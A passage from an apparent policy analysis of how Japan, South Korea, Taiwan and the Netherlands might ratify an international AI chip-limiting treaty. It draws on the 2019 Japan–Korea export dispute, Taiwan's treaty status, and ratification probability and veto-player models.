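Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and Japanese companies used Korean forced labour during the Second World War. In October and November 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to compensate victims. Japan replied that the 1965 agreements restoring relations had settled all such claims in return for grants and loans, which Inquirer's *The other trade war* puts at $800 million. The court held that those agreements did not cover damages for forced labour under an illegal occupation.

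On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced new licensing rules for exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide (a plastic film used in screens), photoresist, and hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers). Exporters could previously cover many shipments with one bulk licence. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each contract and had to apply to METI's head office instead of a regional one, according to Baker McKenzie's *International Trade & Commerce* (2019). METI could do this under existing export law, so Korean firms got three days' notice and the Diet had no vote.

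METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the products, which can have military uses. It also said relations of trust between the countries had been "significantly harmed", as BSS reported at the time. Most news media treated the rules as retaliation for the court rulings. The security concern may have been real, but METI's reference to trust makes it hard to believe that the rulings played no part.

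The dispute spread on 2 August, when the Japanese government decided to remove South Korea from its white list of preferred export destinations, with effect from 28 August (EY (2019)). *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft*, from the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, argued that critics exaggerated the change, since exporters lost only the simplest type of bulk licence and could still use another. Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* agreed that Japan had not banned anything, but pointed out that the rules carried the threat of a ban. South Korea took Japan off its own preferred list in September.

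On 22 August the South Korean government said it would end GSOMIA, the agreement under which the two countries share military intelligence, mostly about North Korea. After strong American pressure, it suspended that decision on 22 November, hours before the agreement would have expired. It also paused a complaint it had brought at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to METI, officials held two rounds of talks on export controls, in December and March. The talks did not settle the matter, and South Korea revived the complaint in June 2020. The WTO set up a panel on 29 July, as Asia Economy's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO* reported, but the panel never ruled.

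Japan and South Korea repaired relations in 2023, after both had changed leaders. On 6 March President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced that a Korean foundation, funded by Korean companies, would pay the forced-labour victims. Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo ten days later. METI announced the return of bulk licences that day, South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint, and the intelligence agreement went back to normal. South Korea restored Japan to its preferred list in April, and Japan did the same for South Korea in July.

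### What the controls did to trade

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) uses data from January 2018 to May 2021 to compare Japan's sales of the three chemicals to South Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries.

| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports in 2018 | Change in Japanese exports to South Korea | Where South Korea turned |
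|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 96.8% in the first three months; still low in 2021 | The United States, Taiwan and Korean producers |
| Photoresist | 88% | No clear fall | Belgium, for EUV photoresist |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No clear change | No visible switch |

The photoresist result is weak evidence of what a broad ban would do, because the rules covered mainly the kind used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1 percent by weight of the trade category that Makioka and Zhang could measure. METI also allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales from December 2019.

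Imports of photoresist from Belgium increased roughly tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests a switch to the expensive EUV kind. This fits press reports that Samsung had started buying from a Belgian joint venture between the research centre Imec and JSR, the Japanese photoresist maker. If those reports are right, Samsung avoided the Japanese licensing rules but still depended on a Japanese company.

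Nobody has shown that South Korean chip output fell because of the controls. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in chip exports in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak worldwide and they call the result inconclusive. They also estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter, and suggest that firms short of chemicals postponed buying it. The memory slump seems at least as good an explanation, because chipmakers order these machines many months ahead and cut investment when prices are low.

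*The other trade war* (Balistreri and Shin, 2022) used an economic model to estimate that the controls and the Korean boycott of Japanese goods that followed still cost South Korea $1.0 billion and Japan $346 million. Some Japanese suppliers did much worse than the national figure implies. Stella Chemifa could not export liquid hydrogen fluoride to South Korea until November 2019, and its third-quarter operating profit was 88 percent lower than a year earlier (Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*).

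### How far South Korea replaced Japanese supplies

In June 2021 a South Korean official said that dependence on Japan was declining "across the board", according to Daum News' *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. The government had promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support domestic production of 100 items. In 2019, imports from Japan had fallen below 10 percent of all South Korean imports for the first time since records began in 1965. But Kim's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions* reported that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry found this drop was due more to other industries than to materials and components.

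Independent studies support the narrower claim that Korean firms seem to have expanded production of products they already more or less knew how to make. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that Korean firms able to make the restricted materials built more capacity and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. The subsidies were associated with higher profits but had no detectable effect on research. By September 2020, Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its manufacturing.

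Nikkei found that South Korea's imports of materials and equipment from Japan were rising again by 2022, based on trade data cited in Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. When METI restored bulk licences, Mizuho Bank expected in *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023) that sales of Japanese hydrogen fluoride would not return to their old level, because Korean chipmakers had no reason to switch back. Japanese companies still led the world in EUV photoresist.

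South Korea's dependence on Japan now extends directly to AI chips. In *LG화학, HBM 접합소재 독립 이끈다*, 권 (2026) reports that South Korea has relied on Japan for the materials that bond the layers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that LG Chem has only begun to develop one of the main substitutes. In a separate column, 권 (2026) reports that Korean companies supply only about 20 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment, little changed from 22 percent in 2011.

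### Why each state might wait for the other

Suppose the MIRI draft were in force between the United States and China. If Japan ratified before South Korea, Tokyo Electron would lose sales to Samsung and SK hynix, two of its most important customers, because members may not sell chipmaking machines to outsiders. If South Korea ratified first, its memory plants would face caps and inspections while plants in Japan, including the one in Hiroshima where Micron makes HBM, would not. Japan could also still delay licences for chemical exports to South Korea. South Korea responded to Japan's 2019 export controls by developing its own supplies, but the draft's limits on fabrication research could make that harder to do again.

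The table gives each government's payoff on an invented scale, with Japan's first.

| | South Korea ratifies | South Korea waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan ratifies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Japan waits** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government does best if both ratify and worst if it ratifies alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

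If Japan thinks South Korea will ratify with probability *p*, ratifying is worth 3*p* to Japan on average, and waiting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Japan should therefore ratify only if *p* is more than one half. If ratifying alone were worth −3 instead of 0, Japan would need to be more than 80 percent sure that South Korea would ratify. Distrust can stop the treaty by lowering *p*, even when both governments want it.

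Ratification is public, which should help because South Korea could see that Japan had ratified. South Korea would then gain by following, since ratifying would be worth 3 to it and waiting only 2. But the National Assembly could take a year to vote, or reject the treaty, and Japanese firms would lose sales in the meantime. Japan also couldn't be certain of South Korea's payoffs. If waiting while Japan was bound were worth 4 to South Korea, it would never follow.

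### Ratifying together

The simplest remedy is for both governments to deposit their ratifications on the same day. Each parliament could approve the treaty at its own pace, and its government would then hold the signed document until the other was ready. This removes the two outcomes in which one state is bound alone, leaving only the outcomes with payoffs of 3 for each state or 1 for each. Simultaneous deposit works even if South Korea would prefer to let Japan go first and never follow.

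Governments have coordinated the date on which they join a treaty before. The United States and China submitted their acceptances of the Paris climate agreement together on 3 September 2016. The Netherlands, West Germany, Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg deposited their ratifications of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 2 May 1975. However, a joint date is only a political promise, and a new government could break it after both parliaments had voted.

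Japan could instead ratify on the condition that its duties start only when South Korea ratifies too. Several states, including France, accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons only in relation to other states that had joined it. The official who receives ratifications might not accept one that makes the whole commitment conditional, so putting the condition in the treaty itself would be safer. One clause could start the production caps in Japan and South Korea on the same date, while the rest of the treaty applied elsewhere.

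Requiring both countries to ratify before the treaty takes effect would also make it less risky to ratify first, since neither could be bound without the other. But either country could then hold up the treaty for everyone.

None of these arrangements would protect South Korea from delays in export licensing after ratification. The MIRI draft includes a presumption of approval for AI chip sales, which Korean negotiators would probably want to extend to photoresist and bonding materials, perhaps with a deadline for each licence decision.

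### Relations in 2025 and 2026

Japan and South Korea do not seem to have waited for each other before ratifying arms control treaties. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, a year before Japan, while Japan was first to ratify both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty. But none of these treaties threatened either country's leading export industry, so neither risked much by going first.

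Recent relations are better evidence, and they are surprisingly good. As opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung attacked Yoon's 2023 settlement, but as president he told Japanese newspapers in August 2025 that overturning agreements with Japan would be undesirable. He has since exchanged visits with Takaichi, although she is a conservative with a hard line on wartime history. At their fourth meeting, on 17 November 2026, Lee said public goodwill between the countries was at a record high (The Korea Herald's *Lee, Takaichi hold summit amid record goodwill* (2026)). According to The Korea Times' *Japan to host South Korean president in January* (2026), they plan another summit in Japan in January, but history still hampers military cooperation.

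Cooperation between Japan and South Korea extends to chips. Officials discussed advanced technology at an economic security dialogue in Tokyo on 1 September (The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026)). In October Lee told visiting Japanese executives, including the chairman of Sumitomo Chemical, that cooperation on supply chains for advanced industries was essential (The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for closer S. Korea-Japan supply chain cooperation* (2026)). Japan had already agreed in 2023 to subsidise a Samsung chip-packaging research centre in Yokohama.

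These are mostly friendly words and separate projects. METI could bring back individual licences as quickly as it imposed them in 2019, and LG Chem's work on bonding materials suggests that Korean firms still want alternatives to Japanese suppliers. *日韓経済協力の新たな方向性* (Hayakawa, 2026) proposes building cooperation into the CPTPP, the revised Trans-Pacific Partnership, which would make the cooperation harder for a later government to abandon.

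The original grievance, compensation for forced labour, also resurfaced in December 2023, when South Korea's Supreme Court again ordered Japanese companies to pay victims. Two months later, one victim's family received money that the shipbuilder Hitachi Zosen had deposited with a Korean court. Japan protested but did not tighten its export rules as it had in 2019, at a time when both governments wanted good relations.

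With Lee and Takaichi in office, distrust looks more like a future risk to ratification than a separate obstacle. It would return if either country elected a leader who wanted to reopen the quarrel, and it would matter most if that happened when only one of the two had ratified.

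## Taiwan's position outside the treaty system

Japan and South Korea could manage their distrust by ratifying an AI treaty on the same day, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the processors the treaty would limit, might have no way to ratify it. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan, under its official name, the Republic of China. In 1971 the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications of many worldwide treaties, but no longer accepts any from Taipei. Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, but the UN refused.

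An AI treaty could hardly work without Taiwan. The MIRI draft would bar members from selling chipmaking machines to non-members, so ASML and Tokyo Electron would have to stop supplying TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Taiwanese chemical firms already have a milder version of this problem because Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members since April 2000.

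China would also have to accept whatever formula the drafters chose. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and might offer to ratify on its behalf. When China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature and ratification void. But Chinese officials have no authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese ratification would not give inspectors access to them. Beijing has a reason to compromise, because a cap that did not cover TSMC would leave America's main source of AI chips unrestricted.

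### Five ways to include Taiwan

The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own foreign trade. Taiwan joined under that description in January 2002, three weeks after China, because governments had agreed ten years earlier that China should go first. It has the same rights as other members. In May 2015 the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, accepted a protocol adding an agreement on customs procedures to WTO rules, as Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan's acceptance counted toward the two-thirds of members that the protocol needed. Beijing would probably find Taiwan's equal membership harder to accept in a security treaty than in a trade organisation.

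The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific uses a narrower formula. An annex to its founding convention lets a "fishing entity" accept the rules through its own written instrument, which Taiwan did in 2004. Taiwan takes part in the commission's decisions, but its acceptance could not help bring the convention into force, because a fishing entity could deliver its instrument only after that had happened. The commission's procedures for boarding ships on the high seas apply between Taiwan and a member state only if that state has agreed. An AI treaty could create a similar category for a "chipmaking entity".

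A parallel agreement would leave Taiwan outside the treaty but give it matching duties. The United States and Taiwan sign such agreements through nominally unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. Nuclear inspections are the best precedent. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after 1971, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. American pressure ended a secret Taiwanese nuclear weapons programme in 1988. The IAEA lets governments refuse particular inspectors, and Taipei would surely want the same right so that it could refuse Chinese nationals.

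Taiwan can also adopt a treaty's rules by itself, as it did for the UN convention against corruption with the *Act to Implement United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2015). It has passed similar laws for several human rights treaties, and since 2013 it has invited foreign experts to Taipei to review its record in place of the UN committees. These experts can embarrass the government, but they have no right to return if it stops inviting them.

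The least demanding option is for Taiwan to endorse an agreement without signing it. Taiwan attended the launch of the US-led Pax Silica initiative but did not sign its declaration. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei, according to Focus Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the US in January 2026, and in June Focus Taiwan (2026) still described it as a "non-signatory participant". American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later, as the Stimson Center notes in *All-In on AI*.

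The table applies each model to an AI treaty.

| Model | Whom it would bind | Who could inspect TSMC | Could it count towards entry into force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate customs territory | Taiwan, as a full member | The treaty's inspectorate | Yes |
| Entity with its own instrument | Taiwan, under the treaty's rules | The inspectorate, perhaps with limits on individual states | Only if the drafters departed from the fisheries model |
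| Parallel agreement | Taiwan and whoever signed with it | Whoever the agreement named | Only if the treaty made it a condition |
| Unilateral adoption | People and firms in Taiwan, under its own law | Taiwanese officials and invited guests | No |
| Endorsement without signature | Nobody | Nobody, without a separate arrangement | No |

The "entity" and parallel-agreement models look most realistic, because both can provide real inspections without calling Taiwan a state. But a clause delaying the whole treaty until Taiwan had accepted it would give legislators in Taipei a veto over an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

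Taiwan would also want its place written into the treaty. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an invited observer from 2009 to 2016, while relations with Beijing were fairly good. The invitations stopped after the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Beijing's claim to the island, came to power. Beijing cannot shut Taiwan out of the WTO in this way, because Taiwan has its own seat there.

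### What the Legislative Yuan must approve

Taiwan's constitution gives the Legislative Yuan power to approve treaties but does not define the term. In *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (1993), the Constitutional Court held that a document's name does not determine whether it is a treaty, and that agreements between authorised bodies count as well as agreements between governments. Taiwan could therefore not avoid a legislative vote just by signing through its representative office.

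The Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015 turned the ruling into a procedure. It treats a written international agreement as a treaty if the agreement:

- has "treaty" or "convention" in its name;
- contains a clause on ratification, acceptance, approval or accession;
- affects people's rights and duties;
- concerns important national matters such as defence, foreign affairs, finance or the economy; or
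- conflicts with domestic law or requires changes to it.

The Legislative Yuan must approve any treaty that has a treaty name or a ratification clause. It must also approve other treaties unless a statute authorised them, the legislature consented in advance or their content matches existing law. The government only has to inform the legislature of these exempt treaties once they are in force. The same applies to binding agreements that meet none of the five tests for a treaty, but the government can withhold those altogether if disclosure would harm national security.

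Factory inspections and production caps would need approval under several of these tests. A promise to refuse export licences under existing law might not. However, it would concern the economy, and the opposition could argue that existing law allows officials to refuse a licence but does not require them to do so. If a document's status is in doubt, the foreign and justice ministries decide it together with the ministry responsible for the agreement.

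Legislators in Taipei have more influence over a treaty's text than those in Tokyo or Seoul. They can propose reservations to a multilateral treaty unless the treaty forbids them. If they vote to change a bilateral treaty, the government has to reopen negotiations, so a majority could force it to renegotiate the inspection terms of a parallel agreement with Washington. The Act also lets the president promulgate a treaty directly if no one will accept Taiwan's ratification, so it covers treaties that Taiwan cannot formally join.

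These rules would not cover an agreement with China itself. The 1993 case arose from four agreements that a Taiwanese foundation had signed with its Chinese counterpart, but Taiwan's Constitutional Court declined to say whether the legislature had to approve them. The lack of clear rules contributed to the 2014 Sunflower Movement, in which students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The 2015 Act also excludes agreements with China.

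In 2019, the DPP proposed a much stricter procedure for political agreements with Beijing, including a legislative vote before talks could begin (Taipei Times, 2019). The law passed that year requires three-quarters majorities and a referendum. If Beijing insisted on putting Taiwan's chip obligations in a cross-strait agreement, opponents would surely call it political, and almost nothing contested could pass under that law.

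### The trade agreement with Washington

President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) does not control the legislature. In the January 2024 election it won 51 of the 113 seats, against 52 for the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer relations with China, and 8 for the smaller Taiwan People's Party. Two independents usually side with the KMT. Voters rejected every attempt to recall KMT legislators in 2025, so the balance has hardly changed. By-elections could follow if any legislators won mayoral office on 28 November 2026.

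Together the KMT and TPP can decide what the legislature discusses as well as how it votes. In October 2024 they kept the government's budget bill off the agenda for the third time in a few weeks, with 56 votes out of 106 (Taipei Times, 2024). The 2026 budget passed only in August of that year, after a record delay. On the same day the legislature approved three referendum proposals from the two parties (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan Legislature approves 3 opposition-backed referendum proposals*, 2026). Opponents of an AI agreement could use the same power to put a chip policy to the voters.

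Trade agreements with the United States have tested the treaty procedure twice. Taipei and Washington signed the first part of a trade initiative in June 2023. The KMT demanded a full review, fearing that the government would submit the text only "for reference" after it took effect (Taipei Times (2023)). The legislature, where the DPP still had a majority, approved the agreement that July.

The second and much larger agreement, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, was signed on 12 February 2026. Under it, the United States would charge a 15 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods, with no ordinary duties on top, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In return, Taiwan would remove or reduce nearly all its tariffs on American goods. In *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026), the Global Taiwan Institute called legislative approval the agreement's greatest challenge. The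 KMT expressed "grave concerns" the day after signature, but the two opposition parties had also promised a quick review. In *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (2026), the Taipei Times expected three committees to begin the review jointly within a month.

The review has not started. On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce, and Taiwan's government waited for Washington to explain what would replace them (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026)). Washington opened a new investigation and in late November recommended the same 15 percent rate. It will hold hearings from 25 January 2027, and Taiwan expects the final decision in January or February (東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案* (2026)). Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the cabinet will send the agreement to the legislature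 only after that decision (Newtalk's *美車何時進口零關稅？* (2026)). The economy minister said Taiwan would still have to amend its tariff law after the agreement took effect.

The opposition has not yet blocked anything. The cabinet chose to wait, and it could do so because the 2015 Act sets no deadline for the cabinet. The Act only gives the responsible agency thirty days to send a signed treaty to the cabinet for forwarding. Taiwan plans to submit the accompanying investment memorandum for review, whereas South Korea refused to submit its own.

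In June, Taiwanese economists warned that the United States could raise tariffs if the legislature rejected the Taiwan-US agreement, since the law Washington was using sets no upper limit on them (Liberty Times' *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅* (2026)). Legislators could expect the same kind of pressure over an AI agreement that Washington wanted, which may make rejection unlikely.

If the cabinet and the legislature disagreed over whether an AI agreement needed approval, they might not both accept a ruling by the Constitutional Court. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 requires at least ten justices to hear a constitutional case, but the court has only eight because legislators blocked the nominees for the empty seats, as Focus Taiwan reported. In December 2025, five of the eight ruled the amendment unconstitutional. The KMT and TPP argue that five justices were too few to issue a ruling.

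### TSMC at home

Chips and related components make up about 70 percent of what the United States imports from Taiwan, according to 中央社's *專家：AI推升台對美出口 避免雙重課稅明年有望推進* (2026). TSMC accounted for more than 40 percent of the value of Taiwan's stock market at the end of 2025, and over half of TSMC's revenue came from high-performance computing, which includes AI. A cap on AI chips would therefore hurt Taiwan's economy more directly than a limit on ASML's sales would hurt the Dutch economy.

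The state also owns shares in TSMC. It held nearly half of the company at its founding in 1987, and its National Development Fund still owns about 6.4 percent, or roughly 1.65 billion shares. The stake is worth about NT$2.5 trillion at NT$1,500 a share, close to the price at the end of 2025. A 30 percent fall in the share price would cost the fund about NT$740 billion, equal to a quarter of the central government's yearly budget. The fund has only one seat on TSMC's board, and foreign investors own most of the shares, so ministers could not simply order the company to accept a quota.

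Many Taiwanese also see TSMC as protection. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2001 for the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack on the island. On this argument, China would lose a supplier, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. American controls have weakened the first reason by keeping TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese customers, and TSMC's expansion in Arizona could weaken the second. Sceptics add that Beijing might attack for political reasons whatever the damage to industry.

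A treaty could weaken or strengthen the shield that chipmaking gives Taiwan. If it reduced American demand for AI chips, the United States would lose less by abandoning Taiwan. But an unrestricted race to build superintelligence could give Beijing a reason to blockade or destroy the factories that supplied its rival, and a treaty might remove that reason. Nobody can measure either effect, so a legislator in Taipei could sincerely cite national survival as a reason to vote for or against the same text.

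### Could Taiwan comply without a treaty?

Taiwan's position outside the treaty system may matter little if it would follow an American-backed agreement anyway. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American rules, and in November 2024 it stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers after a letter from the US Commerce Department. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade officials put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on their own export-control list. None of these steps needed a vote. TSMC depends on American customers and tools, and on American military support for the island, so Taiwan could probably stop exports to countries outside the agreement faster than the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could.

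The argument is strong for exports and a chip registry, but weaker for inspections and production caps. Under Taiwan's National Security Act, stealing trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to twelve years in prison if they involve listed technologies, which include the most advanced chip processes. An inspector who took production data to an organisation that China helped run would need an exemption from the legislature. The government would probably also need a statute to compel TSMC to cut its output.

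Voluntary compliance would also do little to reassure Beijing, which would have to trust Taiwanese officials or American inspectors to report how many chips TSMC was making for American companies. Even if Taiwan followed all the rules in the MIRI draft, ASML could not legally sell a machine to TSMC under it without a written exception for Taiwan.

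## How requiring several ratifications multiplies the points of failure

Requiring Taiwan to ratify before the treaty takes effect would add another legislature to a list that might already include those of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each required state adds a possible delay and another way for the treaty to fail, because a cabinet, a parliament or a single party there may be able to block ratification. Adding a state can help only if it makes others more willing to ratify, as might happen if Japan and South Korea were both required.

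### The arithmetic

Nobody has measured how likely any of these states is to ratify an AI treaty, so the probabilities here are assumptions. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each have an 80 percent chance of ratifying and decide independently, the chance that all three ratify is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Adding the United States and China at the same odds lowers it to about 33 percent.

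| Chance for each state | 3 required states | 5 required states | 44 required states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 1% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 10% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 64% |

Miotti's draft avoids this problem because any two ratifications would bring it into force. Even if ten states each had an independent 20 percent chance of ratifying, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least two would ratify, though those states might not make chips.

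When the states' chances of ratifying differ, raising the lowest one increases the joint chance most. If the Netherlands had a 60 percent chance and Japan and South Korea each had 90 percent, the chance that all three would ratify would be 49 percent. Raising the Dutch chance by ten points would add eight points to the joint chance, while raising Japan's by ten would add five.

Delay also grows with each state, but more slowly. Suppose all three states eventually ratify, each taking 18 months on average, and their waits are independent and exponential, meaning that a state's chance of ratifying next month is the same however long it has already taken. On average, the first state ratifies after 6 months, the second 9 months later, and the third 18 months after that. The total is 33 months, or 1.83 times the average for one state.

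For *n* states, the multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*, which is 2.28 for five states and 4.37 for 44. On the same assumptions, a single state has an 86 percent chance of ratifying within three years, but the chance that all three states do so is only 65 percent.

### When one state's decision affects another's

Parliaments that follow the same news and depend on the same ally will not decide independently. If each of the three states has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all three ratify could be anywhere from 40 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 80 percent, if they always decide alike. The lower figure follows because the three 20 percent chances of failure then add up to a 60 percent chance that one state fails.

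A crisis or American pressure affecting all three states would raise the chance that they all ratify. Suppose there is an even chance of a shock that raises each state's probability of ratifying to 95 percent, and that without it the probability is 65 percent. Each state still averages 80 percent, but the chance that all three ratify is 57 percent instead of 51.

Foreign pressure seems to work best when someone at home already wants the same thing. Putnam examined the 1978 Bonn summit in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). At the summit, Japan and West Germany agreed to stimulate their economies, and US President Jimmy Carter agreed to free domestic oil prices. Japan's trade ministry, business groups and some ruling-party politicians already favoured a stimulus, and they used American demands as an argument against the finance ministry. Putnam thinks neither the demands nor the domestic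 supporters would have been enough alone. On an AI treaty, the trade ministry's successor, METI, would have the chipmaker Rapidus to protect, so Washington might have to look for Japanese allies elsewhere.

Requiring all three ratifications can also make governments hesitate. No state risks being bound alone, but a government may not want to hold a difficult vote on a treaty that might never take effect. If Japan and the Netherlands each have an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, South Korea's ratification has a 64 percent chance of bringing the treaty into force. A South Korean president who judged the political damage from the vote to be greater than 64 percent of the treaty's value would wait. The other two governments could reason the same way, and each delay would make the others less confident. But governments do not always reason this way. Japan's lower house approved the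 TPP two days after Donald Trump's election, which had left the agreement with almost no chance of taking effect.

### Counting parties instead of chambers

The treaty would need the agreement of eight bodies across the three states: the Dutch cabinet and both Dutch chambers, Japan's Cabinet and lower house, and South Korea's president, foreign affairs committee and Assembly. If each body had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, and their decisions were independent, the treaty would have a 43 percent chance of getting through all eight.

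Tsebelis (1995) offers a better way to count. A policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart and as each becomes more united. Each veto player prefers some set of policies to the current one, and change is possible only where all these sets overlap. Adding a second chamber with the same preferences as the first leaves the overlap unchanged, so two chambers controlled by the same party count as one veto player.

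South Korea's Democratic Party holds the presidency and a majority in the Assembly, so the three bodies count as roughly one veto player, unless the committee refuses to act. In Japan, the same two parties control the Cabinet and the lower house. In the Netherlands, the cabinet's three parties would need at least two more for a Senate majority, so at least five parties would have to agree, which makes ratification harder than a count of chambers suggests.

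That makes eight parties in all, so if each has a 90 percent chance of approving, the chance that all of them approve is still 43 percent. But South Korea's chance rises from 73 to 90 percent, while the Dutch chance falls from 73 to 59 percent. Even 59 percent may be too low, because parties that have just negotiated a compromise do not vote independently.

Party unity also matters. When a party always votes together, the cabinet has to win the support of the whole party, but it can win over part of a divided one, as the Dutch government did when nine of twelve Christian Democrat senators backed the Ukraine agreement.

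Elections can create new veto players, as they did in Japan in 2024 and 2025. A treaty signed under a united government could therefore need approval from a divided parliament a year or two later, especially if other required states were slow to ratify.

Tsebelis does not treat difficulty in changing policy as a fault in itself. Veto players who slow a treaty's approval can also protect it afterwards. The Dutch government, for example, needs parliamentary approval to leave a treaty as well as to join one. Tsebelis also points out that the situation may change even if no decision is made. AI developers would continue building more capable systems while parliaments debated, so delaying the treaty would not preserve the conditions in which negotiators signed it.

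### How a difficult vote can win concessions

Putnam describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which diplomats bargain with foreign governments while looking for a deal that people at home will accept. He calls the range of deals that would pass at home a win-set. Agreement is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap, so a parliament that is hard to please makes failure more likely, though its demands will shape any agreement that is reached.

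A hypothetical negotiation over a cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production shows both effects. Suppose the United States and China would accept any cap up to 70 percent of current output, and South Korea's Assembly would accept any cap of at least 40 percent. The cap could then be set anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. If the Assembly insisted on at least 60 percent, the range would narrow to 60 to 70 percent, which would be much better for SK hynix and Samsung. If it insisted on at least 75 percent, there would be no deal because no cap would be acceptable to all three.

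American negotiators used this kind of leverage in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who also warned that a negotiator can get stuck in a position the other side cannot accept.

For now, Dutch Prime Minister Jetten could make this argument more convincingly than President Lee, whose party can pass a treaty alone. But Jetten's minority cabinet is also a less reliable partner. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a promise because it cannot get it ratified. If the United States and China feared this from the Dutch government, they might choose a treaty that could take effect without the Netherlands.

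Putnam adds that negotiators who knew what each parliament would accept would never submit a treaty that one of them would reject. Failures should therefore come mostly from misjudgement or from changes after signature, which is a good reason to consult Dutch senators and Korean committee members while the text is still being negotiated. A leader can also win support at home without renegotiating the treaty. *The Ratification Premium* argues that even dovish presidents can get round domestic constraints by making deals with other politicians.

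### The power to hold out

A state can demand more if a treaty cannot take effect without its ratification. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to its other parties with the Netherlands and 85 without it. If the treaty can go ahead either way, Dutch ratification is worth at most 15 to them. If Dutch ratification is required, they lose the full 100 if the Netherlands refuses. Japan and South Korea would have the same power if they were also required, and if each of the three demanded concessions worth 40, the total of 120 would exceed the value of the treaty.

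Governments used this power over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could hardly reach that share without Russia and Japan. Both won more generous credits for their forests that July, as did Canada. Russia then waited until late 2004 to ratify, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

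The last state to ratify has the most leverage, because the others have already held their votes and want the treaty to take effect. If several governments try to be last, ratification will take longer than one would expect from the number of ratifications alone.

A state that holds out also risks losing the treaty if the others give up, and larger countries can punish it. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to offer reluctant governments security benefits and access to AI infrastructure before turning to sanctions. South Korea's dispute over its investment memorandum suggests that an American tariff threat can quickly change the debate in Seoul. These risks make extortion by a chipmaking state less likely, though modest demands from all three could still delay a treaty considerably.

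### Thirty years of waiting for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest real example. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the Article XIV rule that the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. The drafters chose states that took part in the 1996 disarmament negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. A chip treaty's drafters would probably choose the required states similarly, by what they can make.

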